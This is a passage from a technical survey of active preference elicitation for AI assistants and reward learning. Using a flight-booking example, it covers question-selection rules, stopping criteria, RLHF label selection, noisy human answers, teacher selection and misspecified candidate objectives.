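Information gain meets the condition only on average. Suppose the assistant is learning about a regular customer and gives r1 a probability of 90% and r2 and r3 5% each. A question about layovers, which singles out r2, would gain 0.29 bits. Suppose the assistant first asks, "Does anything matter to you besides the fare?" If she says yes, only r2 and r3 are left, and the layover question gains a full bit. If she says no, the layover question gains nothing. Its average gain over both answers falls to 0.1 bits, as submodularity requires,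 even though a yes more than triples it.

EVOI does worse than this. In the ring example, every question has an EVOI of zero on its own, but some become valuable after the first answer. Golovin and Krause prove that without some such condition, and under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of the optimum that grows almost as quickly as the number of available questions.

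Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the score. When questions are scored by the probability they remove, the seat question scores 0.5 and the night question 0.375, so a greedy assistant asks about seats first, as it does with information gain.

The guarantees on the number of questions are also loose. Golovin and Krause analyse generalised binary search, which always asks the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. With n equally likely candidates, it needs on average at most (ln(n − 1) + 1)² times as many questions as the best plan. For 1,000 candidates that factor is about 63, and the counting limit, the fewest yes/no questions that could tell them all apart, is ten. The method usually does far better than its bound, but the bound gives no assurance to a planner who can ask only five questions.

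### Asking several questions at once

Sometimes the assistant has to choose several questions before it hears any answers. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) gives practical reasons for this. Choosing the best next question can mean searching a continuous space of robot movements and resampling the belief about the person's objective while the person waits, and participants in an earlier user study complained about the speed. A batch of questions needs only one round of this work, and several people who share the same preferences can answer it in parallel.

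Questions asked in a batch cannot build on each other's answers. Suppose the assistant knows only that the overnight penalty lies between 0 and 10. If it asks three questions in sequence, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, it narrows the range to 1.25. If it asks all three at once, the best it can do is place them at 2.5, 5 and 7.5, which leaves a range of 2.5. With ten questions, the range is about 0.01 in sequence and 0.9 in a batch.

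This is close to the worst case for batches. Batching loses little when the questions concern separate matters. If the assistant asks about night flights and the distant airport together, it learns everything it would have learned by asking one at a time. The only waste is an unneeded second question when the answer to the first is "yes", which happens 20% of the time.

The questions that score best individually tend to be near-copies of one another, so a batch of them is repetitive. Finding the best batch exactly means considering every combination of answers to every possible batch, and a single batch of ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 combinations. Biyik and colleagues instead look for batches whose questions are both informative and different from one another. Their main method uses a determinantal point process, which picks sets at random but makes a set less likely the more its members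 resemble each other. In simulated robot tasks, the method needed few questions and little time to compute them.

### When to stop asking

A fixed budget is a crude way to limit questions, because some conversations need one and others five. The 2019 paper by Bıyık and colleagues gives each question q a cost c(q) and has the robot stop when no question is worth its cost. With information gain as the measure of worth, the rule is to continue only if

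max over q of [ IG(q, b) − c(q) ] ≥ 0

If the maximum is negative, no list of questions is worth asking. Information gain has diminishing returns, so a list of n questions gains no more than the sum of what each would gain if asked first. The list's gain minus its cost is therefore at most n times the maximum, which is negative. If the maximum is zero or more, asking the best question loses nothing on average.

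The proof covers lists of questions that the robot fixes in advance, and its conclusion can fail when later questions depend on earlier answers. In the regular customer example, the assistant puts 90% on r1 and 5% each on r2 and r3. If every question costs 0.5 bits, the best single question, whether anything matters besides the fare, gains only 0.47 bits, so the assistant stops under the rule. But it could ask that question and follow up about layovers only after a "yes", which happens 10% of the time. That plan gains 0.57 bits and costs 0.55 on average, so the rule gives up only about 0.02 bits here.

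The one-step rule loses much more if the score is EVOI. In the ring example, no single question has any value, so the rule stops before asking anything. Boutilier's formulation needs no separate stopping rule, because V(b) already compares deciding now with the best continuation.

Costs in bits are also hard to set. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave a lower cost to comparisons whose two options differed mainly in one feature, since these should be easier to interpret. They used 100 simulated users to set the overall cost level so that the robot would stop once its estimate of the reward had levelled off. They then tested the rule on 100 other simulated users in four robot tasks, and it stopped close to the best moment in all four. This shows that the rule can find the point where learning levels off, but not that a real person would want the robot to stop there. That depends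 on what her time is worth, which the simulations couldn't measure.

### Asking or acting

An assistant that measures both the worth of a question and the trouble it causes in the traveller's own units can work out exactly when to interrupt her. Let p be the probability that she is r4, who minds night flights. If the assistant books X without asking, it risks losing 6 points with probability p. If it books Y, it risks losing 4 points with probability 1 − p. A correct answer removes whichever of these risks it would have taken, so

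EVOI = the smaller of 6p and 4(1 − p)

If an interruption costs her 1 point, or $10, the assistant should ask when p is between 17% and 75%. Otherwise it should book without asking, choosing X if p is below that range and Y if p is above it. The range depends on how bad a mistake would be. If r4 deducted 60 points instead of 10 for night flights, the assistant should ask when p exceeds about 2%, and the upper end would stay at 75%.

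The calculation depends heavily on the list of candidate objectives. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, a language model writes that list. If the list includes only one reading of the request, the expected value of information (EVOI) is zero and the assistant acts without asking a question.

Language-model agents also tend to act when they should ask. *LHAW* and Pochampally's tests showed that they often fail to notice what a request leaves out, and that they ask less readily when carrying out a task than when judging one.

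### When the budget runs out with candidates left

If the questions end before the decision is settled, the outcome depends on how the assistant plans with the remaining candidate objectives. Suppose the traveller hangs up before answering anything, and the candidates are r1 to r4 and the objective of the person from the first section to whom the trip is worth only 9 points. The assistant can book X, book Y or book nothing.

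| Rule | X | Y | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, all five equally likely | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0 | X |
| Largest regret | 6 | 5 | 10 | Y |
| Worst value | −1 | −5 | 0 | Nothing |

Each rule makes a different choice. A maximin planner is more cautious for every question it leaves unasked, so it does worst when it can ask only a few. The regret planner still books a flight and can tell her that it is at most 5 points, or $50, worse than the best choice. Truthful answers can never raise that bound, so it holds whenever she stops answering. The expected-value planner does best on average if its probabilities are right, but it can't give her such a bound.

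An assistant with one question left can show the user a shortlist and act on their choice, since the best shortlist to offer is also the best question to ask.

### Human labels for language models

A company that trains a language model may be able to ask people tens of thousands of questions, but that is still too few to cover everything. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices, or labels, to fit a reward model, which scores new responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In the simplest version, the reward model is linear, and its features are numbers, often several thousand, that the language model computes for each response.

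Labels are expensive, especially in fields such as medicine where the labeller must be an expert. Developers usually have far more pairs of responses than they can afford to label, so they must choose which pairs to send to labellers.

Many methods choose pairs of responses based on how uncertain the model's estimates are. If z is the difference between the features of two responses and θ is the true weights, the first response is better when the margin z · θ is positive. Once humans have labeled some pairs, the model has a confidence interval for each margin. G-optimal designs try to shorten the widest of these intervals, while D-optimal designs shrink the overall uncertainty about the weights.

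Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both overlook where the interval lies. Suppose the interval for one pair runs from 0.5 to 3.5 and the interval for another from −0.4 to 0.6. The first is three times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the model already knows which response is better. Another label is more useful on the second pair. Their greedy method scores each pair by how far its interval would have to shift or shrink to clear zero:

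score = half-width of the interval − distance of the estimate from zero

The first pair scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the second scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The method labels the highest-scoring pair, updates the model and repeats.

Zhao and Jun apply the idea behind expected value of information (EVOI) to a new kind of decision, namely which response people prefer in each pair. The important difference is that they count a pair as right or wrong however close the two responses are, so their method spends most of its labels on near-ties, where a mistake matters least. This makes sense if a reward model has to rank responses faithfully, but many of those labels help little if it only has to keep the language model away from bad responses.

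#### The guarantee on the number of labels

Zhao and Jun also give a second algorithm, with a guarantee on how many labels it needs to classify every pair correctly with high probability. The main term is

ρ\* = min over λ of [ max over pairs z of (variance of the estimated margin of z under λ) / (z · θ)² ]

Here λ is the share of the labels that goes to each pair, and the variance is what would remain after one label's worth of data. A pair is hard if its margin is small compared with the uncertainty about it. The best allocation makes the hardest pair as easy as possible, and that pair's difficulty determines how many labels are needed. Halving the margin of the closest pair can quadruple that number. The full bound multiplies ρ\* by logarithmic factors and adds terms that depend on the closest margin only through a logarithm.

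Earlier guarantees for this problem assumed the worst possible set of pairs, so they were no better for an easy one. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any equally reliable method needs. ρ\* is at most about three times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound if the better response never wins more than 95% of the time, and at most 19 times that quantity if it never wins more than 99.3% of the time.

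For example, suppose d unrelated pairs all have a margin of 1 except one, which has a small margin ε. A G-optimal method divides its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as d/ε². The greedy method uses fewer because it stops labelling the easy pairs early, so its total grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

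The algorithm with the guarantee has two practical drawbacks. It requires a bound, set in advance, on how one-sided any pair can be. It also needs a second round of labels for every pair it selected, because the statistical theory doesn't cover fitting the final model to adaptively chosen labels.

#### Measured gains

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless responses. They kept the language model that computed the features (Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters) fixed and learned only the final weights, in batches of 50 labels, averaging results over 50 runs. With the greedy method, the reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately than with random selection or any of four other active methods. The D-optimal method did well at first and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs that the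 model scores as closest to a tie, started slowly and almost caught up.

Each reward model then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy method beat all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets. Its margin over the D-optimal method was small, and some of the confidence intervals in the comparison included zero. The experiments measure reward model quality at a given number of labels, and the paper leaves open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it. The labels came from an existing dataset, so nobody had to answer the selected questions. Near-ties may take real labellers longer than the average pair.

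### When random questions do as well

Active selection can do worse than random selection, as it did on Zhao and Jun's artificial data. Of the 100 pairs, 60 were easy and 40 were hard, and the hard pairs all differed in much the same direction. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing the hard pairs, so it learned almost nothing about the other directions. Even after 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than random selection had.

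Random questions were also competitive with questions chosen by information gain in Lindner and colleagues' corridor environment, and with questions about the individually safest flats in Viappiani and Boutilier's rental experiments. In each case the rule concentrated its questions on something the decision did not depend on, while random selection at least spread them widely.

Golovin and Krause point to a statistical reason as well. A random sample of labelled examples is representative, so standard theory can be used to predict how well a model fitted to it will do on new examples. A sample chosen by the system is not representative, and without care the system can need more labels than it would with a random sample to reach the same accuracy. One safe approach is to draw a large random pool of unlabelled examples, then ask for labels only until the answers imply all the remaining ones.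 The system then has a fully labelled random sample, often after asking for only a fraction of the labels.

Another remedy is to combine uncertainty with an estimate of what matters to the final policy. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) study an AI that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can get reward labels for only a few of the recorded steps. They bound how far its policy can fall short of the best one by the sum of two terms. The first depends on the record itself, and labels cannot reduce it. The second is the uncertainty about rewards in the situations that the best policy would visit.

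Nobody knows in advance which situations those are, so the method uses its current policy as a guide. It requests labels for steps whose reward is uncertain and from which the AI could reach situations that now look valuable. If it considered only uncertainty, it might request labels for situations that no good policy would come near, and if it considered only value, it would rely on a reward model that may still be wrong. Across a range of tasks, the combined method performed nearly as well as an AI with every reward labelled.

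Choosing questions at random works poorly when few of them matter and only a few can be asked. If an assistant could ask about any of 20 features of a flight and only the departure time affected the booking, three random questions would include the right one 15% of the time. Eighteen would include it 90% of the time, and choosing carefully would hardly be worth the computation.

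## Noisy and mistaken answers

Suppose one in ten of the traveller's answers is wrong because she misreads a question or taps the wrong button. The assistant asks whether she minds night flights, and she says no. If the assistant keeps a set of candidates without probabilities, it deletes r4, books flight X and calculates a worst-case regret of zero. If r4 is correct, that guarantee is false and she loses 6 points.

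### Deleting a candidate or lowering its probability

An assistant with a belief keeps r4 and makes it less likely. Starting from 25% for each candidate, Bayes' rule gives

P(r4 | "no") = (0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 3.6%

A second "no" lowers this to 0.4%, provided that a mistake in one answer doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. Both kinds of assistant book X after the first "no". If she then says "yes", the bare set becomes empty, while the belief in r4 returns to 25%, because two equally reliable answers that disagree cancel out.

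Deletion also gets riskier with every question. If one answer in ten is wrong, the right objective remains after ten answers 35% of the time. Even with one mistake in a hundred, it would remain after the 160 answers of the car-rental experiment 20% of the time.

An assistant that assigns probabilities to the candidate objectives can get a probabilistic guarantee on its regret. It takes the smallest group of candidates whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and minimises worst-case regret within that group.

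| Answers so far | Belief in r4 | With a 95% set | With a 99% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | keeps r4, books Y | keeps r4, books Y |
| One "no" | 3.6% | drops r4, books X | keeps r4, books Y |
| Two independent "no"s | 0.4% | drops r4, books X | drops r4, books X |

An assistant using the 99% set stays cautious for one more question, and if it can't reach her again, that caution will probably lose her 4 points. An assistant that maximises expected value would not ask the second question, because even a "yes" would only raise the probability of r4 back to 25%, and X would still have an expected value of 7.5 points against 6 for Y.

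Neither percentage reflects how bad a mistake would be. Suppose r4 describes someone with a medical reason to avoid night flights, and her penalty is 600 points instead of 10. After one "no", the 95% set still excludes r4 and the AI books X, even though the expected value of X is now about −11.

A set without probabilities can also tolerate mistakes. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* describes a version that removes a candidate only when it contradicts more than a fixed share of the answers. If the assistant allows one mistake, r4 stays after one "no" and is removed after two. The share is hard to choose. If the assistant allows one mistake in ten because that is her average, then over ten questions she will still make more than one mistake 26% of the time, and the set will lose the right objective.

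Some mistakes are limited in size because people rarely confuse options that differ a lot. The simulations in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* add a random number between −δ and δ to the difference in value, so an answer can be wrong only if the options' values differ by less than δ. If δ were 3 points, a traveller with objective r4, who loses 6 points by taking X, would never pick X, so the assistant could safely delete r4 when someone does. The paper's algorithm had 30% less error than its rival under this kind of noise, a main reason the researchers chose it for a study with real stakeholders.

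### Questions that people can answer

How often people err depends partly on what the AI asks them. One popular rule for choosing questions, volume removal, picks the question whose answer should remove the most probability from the belief. For a choice between two options A and B, it maximises

1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the AI's predictions of how likely the person is to pick each. The score peaks at 0.5, when the prediction is fifty-fifty. That can happen because the AI doesn't know which option the person prefers, which makes the question useful. It can also happen because the person has no preference, and then her answer is a coin toss.

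With β at 0.5, the flight example gives these scores:

| Options | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| X and the same flight for $1 more | 0.50 | 0 |
| X and X | 0.50 | 0 |

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible volume-removal score. In their example, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. The best way to halve the range is to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but nobody can tell these apart. Volume removal had still worked well in earlier research, which they attribute to the difficulty of the search, since it tends to stop at some other question before it finds the useless one.

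Generalised binary search, too, can perform very poorly when some answers are wrong, as Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) show in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*. They propose a different greedy method, with a guarantee that holds even if the mistakes are correlated.

Information gain avoids near-ties without any extra rule, because it equals the AI's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own, averaged over the candidates:

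IG = H(answer) − [ average over r of H(answer, given r) ]

For two identical flights both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with simulated users in four robot tasks. The users gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially in the early questions, and slightly fewer than with random questions. The robots also learned the objective faster with information gain.

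They then tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each saw 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that participants could not tell apart. After those tasks, participants watched the behaviour the robot had learned under each rule and preferred the behaviour learned under information gain.

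Letting people say that two options are about equal can also reduce mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues add this answer to the usual formula with a parameter δ, here the smallest difference a person can notice. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, a traveller with objective r1 picks X 73% of the time, says "about equal" 22% of the time and picks Y by mistake 5% of the time. Without the extra answer, she would pick Y 12% of the time. In the simulations, this option consistently reduced wrong answers under both rules.

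A bigger gap in value may not make a question easier when the options have little in common, although the usual formula implies that it always does. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer unreliably when two items are entirely dissimilar, as they do when the items are nearly identical, and they choose questions with a response model that allows for both. For example, a traveller may find it harder to choose between a night flight and a week at home than between two flights. If dissimilar options are harder to compare, rules that favour the largest differences, such as Wilde and colleagues' regret rule, may produce harder questions than their simulations suggest.

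Easier questions also take people less time to answer. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed online workers as they judged whether words were positive or negative. Labelling one word took about 4.4 seconds, picking and labelling the most extreme of four took 6.5, and ranking four took 17.3. With simulated annotators based on human data, a classifier needed 1,310 single labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings to reach 75% accuracy. Rankings needed the fewest questions, but picks took the least total time, about 51 minutes compared with 55 for rankings and 95 for single labels. The researchers suggest dividing a question's information gain by its expected time.

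### Misjudging how often a person errs

All these calculations need a value for the rationality parameter β, and researchers often just set it to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* examines what happens when the assumed value is wrong. The paper's advice to guess low rests on three results about the assumed β:

- If the person never errs, the right objective is among those that best explain her choices, whatever value the AI assumes.
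- The higher the assumed value, the more confident the AI becomes after each answer.
- If she does pick a worse option, the probability that the AI assigns to that choice under the right objective is at most exp(−β × the loss), so it shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Suppose the traveller has objective r4 and picks X by mistake, for a loss of 6. If the assistant assumes a β of 0.1, its belief in r4 stays at 16%. With a β of 0.5, it falls to about 2%. With a β of 2, it falls to about two in a million, and even an assistant that keeps a 99% set would drop r4 and stop asking.

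Guessing β too low can also lead to the wrong booking. Suppose the same traveller answers correctly and picks Y. With an assumed β of 0.1, the assistant's belief in r4 rises only to 35%, below the 40% at which it switches flights, so it books X even though she chose Y. With an assumed β of 2, it would have booked the right flight. Guessing low is a poor choice if the assistant can ask only one question, but it is safer if the assistant can ask several, because the extra answers make up for the lost confidence.

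It is better to measure β. The researchers did this by giving a person a known objective, asking for feedback as if that objective were hers, and finding the β that best explained her mistakes. An airline could ask customers to choose flights for an imaginary traveller who would pay $100 to avoid flying overnight. In simulated grid worlds, after 20 such calibration answers, the AI learned almost as well as if it had known the true β. When the simulated people erred often, it did much better with the measured β than with the default of 1.

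The value of β also affects what the AI should ask for. A demonstration lets the person choose among all possible courses of behaviour, so it can be very informative, but one from somebody who errs often will probably reveal little. A comparison offers only two options, but the AI can choose both to be informative. In the simulations, demonstrations gave more information at high values of β, and comparisons gave more at low values. An AI that overestimates how well people demonstrate will therefore ask for demonstrations when comparisons would be more informative.

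In a small user study, seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Fitting β to each person's feedback improved learning from demonstrations, especially when the AI could choose between the two kinds of question. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The method assumes that people can answer faithfully for an objective they don't hold, and the researchers leave open how to estimate β when people can't do this.

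### Choosing whom to ask

Sometimes several people could answer. Suppose the traveller always knows whether she minds night flights, while her partner gets it wrong one time in ten. The expected value of information is 1.5 points for asking her and 1.05 for asking her partner. If asking the partner costs at least 0.45 points, or $4.50, less than interrupting her, the assistant should ask the partner.

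People who label data for language models differ in reliability too. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that labellers and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known projects, which still treated all the labels as coming from one person.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) find in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that the most reliable person available is often not the best one to ask, because a person's mistakes reveal how close two options are. Suppose the assistant knows that the overnight penalty is either 5 or 10 points. The traveller prefers Y either way, so somebody who never errs always picks Y for her and the answer carries no information. Somebody with a β of 0.5 picks X 38% of the time if the penalty is 5, but only 5% of the time if it is 10, so their answer gives the assistant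 about 0.13 bits of information on average.

Their algorithm draws two items at random, calculates how much each teacher's answer should reduce the error in the belief, and asks the teacher who would reduce it most. They tested it on a simulated restaurant recommender with three features and 21 teachers, whose β ranged from 0 to 4. The algorithm beat always asking the most reliable teacher, asking one at random, and always asking the teacher with a β of 1. It asked reliable teachers first, to learn which features were good or bad, and less reliable ones later, to learn how good or bad they were.

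The advantage of less reliable teachers depends on the questions being random. If the assistant could choose the question as well, it could ask the reliable person to compare X with a day flight that costs $170. That flight is worth 3 points, while X is worth 5 if the penalty is 5 and 0 if it is 10. The answer would reveal the penalty, a full bit of information. The penalty also does not affect the choice between X and Y, so it is worth learning only for later trips.

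Freedman and colleagues also consider when to ask. In their example, a program recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. Each day it either recommends a conference, without learning how useful the papers were, or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. The professors range from one who answers at random to one who is almost never wrong. The program plans several steps ahead, using the same kind of model that Boutilier used for whole conversations.

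The planner earned more in simulation than programs that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. Those programs found the best conference about as often, but used more days asking questions. A version of the planner that chose when to ask but got a random professor each time typically failed to find the best conference, so choosing whom to ask mattered at least as much as choosing when.

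In a second experiment, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of differing cost and accuracy, and the task was to find the best vaccine while keeping infections low. A program that vaccinated people without testing them scored slightly higher on average because it paid nothing for tests, but never learned which vaccine was best.

A person's reliability may also depend on the subject. The traveller's partner may know how she feels about night flights but not what she packs. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Liu and colleagues note that many methods for choosing teachers assume the same expertise in every context. Their method instead selects questions and teachers together to reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward weights as much as possible. They report that this outperforms choosing only the questions or only the teachers. Like Barnett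 and colleagues' algorithm, the method does not settle what to do if the teachers want different things.

### Mistakes that repetition does not correct

If the traveller's mistakes are independent, the assistant can ask the same question several times and go with the majority. With one mistake in ten, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9% of the time. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that repetition makes a noisy problem almost noise-free but requires more questions.

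Other mistakes are persistent, meaning the same question always gets the same answer. Suppose the traveller thinks "night flight" means one that lands late in the evening. However often the assistant asks whether she minds night flights, she will say no. The belief in r4 should stay at 3.6% after the second "no", because it adds no information. But an assistant that assumes independent mistakes lowers the belief to 0.4% and drops r4 from the 99% set. Golovin and Krause note that the early guarantees for generalised binary search covered only independent mistakes, and that methods with guarantees for persistent ones came later.

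Real answers fall somewhere between the two. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) put the same moral scenarios to people more than once. In the second of its two studies, most participants gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, but only 5 of 52 did so every time. Answers to controversial scenarios changed significantly more often, and some participants were consistent on these only half the time. This pattern fits the usual formula, which predicts more changes when options are close in value. But a participant who changes half of their answers may not have a settled view for the AI to find.

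The assistant can change a question instead of repeating it. "May I book the flight that leaves at 1 a.m.?" would expose the misunderstanding about night flights. The assistant can also ask someone else who is unlikely to make the same mistake.

When several people have answered the same questions, their disagreements reveal who errs and how. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure that alternately refines its estimates of the true preferences and of each person's reliability. For each person, it keeps a table of how often they give each possible answer, depending on which answer is right. A person who reliably gives the opposite of the right answer is therefore as useful as one who is reliably correct. The procedure works only if a true preference exists and most people don't make the same mistake, because it relies entirely on their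 answers.

A bias can also distort how a person judges the options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested three, and asked whether fitting β could make up for them:

| Bias of the simulated person | Did fitting β improve on a default of 1? |
|---|---|
| Myopia: gives too little weight to later rewards | Yes |
| Attention to extremes: judges an experience by its most intense moments | Yes |
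| Optimism or pessimism: misjudges how likely good outcomes are | No |

Even where fitting β helped, the AI often learned much less than it could have from an exact model of the bias. An optimist's mistakes are systematic rather than random. For example, a traveller who is always sure she'll sleep on the plane will keep choosing the night flight and regretting it, and a lower β would only make the assistant slower to conclude that she prefers night flights. In some of the simulations, every candidate objective explained the biased behaviour about equally well, so no number of demonstrations could have identified the right one.

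### Features that a person overlooked

Inattention is a systematic error that an AI can sometimes detect. Merker and colleagues' robot uses an earlier method to sort features into three groups, then asks about the poorly taught ones. Features count as well taught if the person controlled them consistently across demonstrations, and as poorly taught if they varied a lot. A language model identifies the third group, features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

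The robot then adjusts its belief before it asks anything. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. The remaining uncertainty is almost all about the features that the person neglected, so ordinary information gain mostly selects questions about those features. If the robot had kept its original belief, it would have had to use its first questions to correct false conclusions from the demonstrations.

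The simulations involved a robot arm that carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. The 13% gain over the standard method after five questions is an average over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. After ten questions, the gain was still 11.3%. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task. However, if the robot wrongly classed a feature as poorly taught, it threw away good information and started out worse than it needed to.

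In the user study, 12 people tried the coffee task under four conditions, with and without the adjusted belief and with and without an explanation of which features to focus on. They answered ten questions for each of two neglected features. The adjusted belief and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier and the workload lower when they had explanations, but they did not clearly prefer any condition. The researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis in every condition, so the study doesn't show how much people would gain if the robot had to make the diagnosis itself.

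In simulation, narrowing the person's attention to a single unclear feature eventually hurt learning, which levelled off below the standard method when the robot gave explanations but kept its original belief. The flight example shows why. Suppose the assistant tells the traveller to consider only departure times when choosing between X and Y. She picks Y if she minds night flights at all, whether her penalty is 1 point or 10. The assistant learns that the penalty is above zero, but the booking depends on whether it is above 4, which the assistant can learn only from a choice that includes the fare.

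The robot's representation made this worse because its weights could not exceed a fixed total length. As the robot became more certain of the neglected feature's weight, the weights of the well-taught features shrank. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot's uncertainty falls, but they have not yet tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions partway would confuse people.

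### Whether choosing questions still pays when answers are noisy

Noise makes every question less informative, but Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, found in simulation that it increased the benefit of choosing questions carefully. They study assistive devices such as exoskeletons, where a person has to try each setting before comparing it with the last one. The AI doesn't know in advance how a setting will affect her, so it has to learn that as well as her preferences. It therefore asks about the settings where it is least sure what she would choose, and also considers how much each trial would teach it about her body's response.

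The simulated users judged each option with a small random error. They picked the worse of two options 24% of the time when the gap in value was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, 7.9% at 0.04 and 0.23% at 0.08. With more noise, every method needed more questions, but active selection's advantage over random questions grew. Park and Collins credit this to information gain, which separates uncertainty that an answer can reduce from uncertainty that comes only from the person's errors. Random questions often compare options of nearly equal value, where the answer is mostly noise.

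At the default noise level, the AI needed 958 comparisons to reduce its error rate in predicting preferences to 10% when questions were chosen at random. It needed 563 when they were chosen by information gain, and 413 with the method of Park and Collins. The test set included many pairs that were almost tied. On pairs with a gap of at least 0.08, the AI needed about 50 comparisons with their method.

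The errors in these simulations were independent and quickly became less common as the gap in value between the options widened, so they were the kind that information gain is designed to avoid. Park and Collins have not yet tested the method on people. At two minutes per comparison, 413 comparisons would take nearly 14 hours, while 50 would take less than two.

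## When asking does not lead to the right objective

The methods described so far assume that the right objective is among the candidates, that the way the AI asks does not change what the person wants, and that the AI continues to have a reason to ask. Any of these assumptions can be false, and a better rule for choosing questions does not fix that.

### A concern that no candidate represents

Suppose the traveller sleeps well on planes and does not mind night flights, but dislikes the distant airport that X uses. X is worth 0 to her and Y is worth 6. The assistant's candidates are still r1 to r4, and none of them mentions airports. When the assistant asks her to choose between X and Y, she picks Y. With β at 0.5, its belief in r4 rises from 25% to 73%. After two more questions in which the night flight leaves from the distant airport and she picks the other flight, the belief reaches 99.4%.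 Entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 0.06, so the questioning seems to have gone very well, even though r4 leaves out her reason for choosing Y.

For her next trip, the assistant can book a $100 night flight from the near airport or a $140 day flight from the distant one. It books the day flight, which is worth −4 to her, although the night flight is worth 10. If it had asked nothing, it would have booked the night flight.

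Bayes' rule moves probability between the candidates on the list, so their total stays at 100% however badly they all fit. People also have reasons that the AI's designers did not think of. When the true objective is missing from the list, belief therefore collects on whichever candidate best imitates it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. A set of candidates without probabilities has the same problem. Her choices would rule out r1, r2 and r3, and the assistant would then calculate a worst-case regret of zero for a booking that loses her 14 points.

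Worst-case planning does not help either. Inverse reward design kept the robot off the lava because the robot's measurements differed between lava and other ground, so some of its candidate objectives penalised lava. If lava and dirt had produced the same measurements, every candidate would have treated them the same, and the most cautious plan would have crossed the lava.

Careful question selection can even hide the problem. Suppose the assistant could offer two $140 day flights that differ only in their airport. Under all four candidates, the flights have equal value and she is equally likely to choose either, so the question has zero information gain and zero EVOI, and the assistant never asks it. If it did ask about six such pairs and she chose the near airport every time, that result would have had a probability of 1 in 64 under every candidate.

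Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse the general case, in which a system chooses its own data to fit a model that cannot be exactly right. The system relies on the model twice, to choose the data and to interpret them, so a wrong model does damage twice. For numerical predictions, they split the expected squared error into three parts, each averaged over the situations the system will face:

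error = (best − truth)² + (learned − best)² + 2 · (best − truth) · (learned − best)

Here "best" is the prediction of the best available model and "learned" is the prediction of the model the system ends up with. More data cannot reduce the first part. The third part is positive when the learned model errs in the same direction as the best one, and negative when the two errors offset each other. Information gain does not account for the third part or for whether the chosen data resemble the situations to come. Tang and colleagues add a term for each, and in their experiments the resulting rule beat rules that selected data only for being informative, only for being representative, or for both. For the flight assistant, representative questions would be about flights the traveller is likely to be offered, including pairs that the candidate objectives rank as ties.

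### Checking whether any candidate fits

An AI can also check how well its candidate objectives explain the answers. Suppose the assistant asks the traveller directly whether she minds night flights, a question she answers wrongly one time in ten. She says no, then picks Y over X. The probability of this pair of answers is about 11% under r1, r2 or r3 and 10% under r4. The Bayesian update depends only on the ratios between these probabilities, so the belief in r4 ends at 23%, close to where it started, as if she had made a mistake somewhere. An objective that penalised the distant airport would have given the same pair a probability of 86%.

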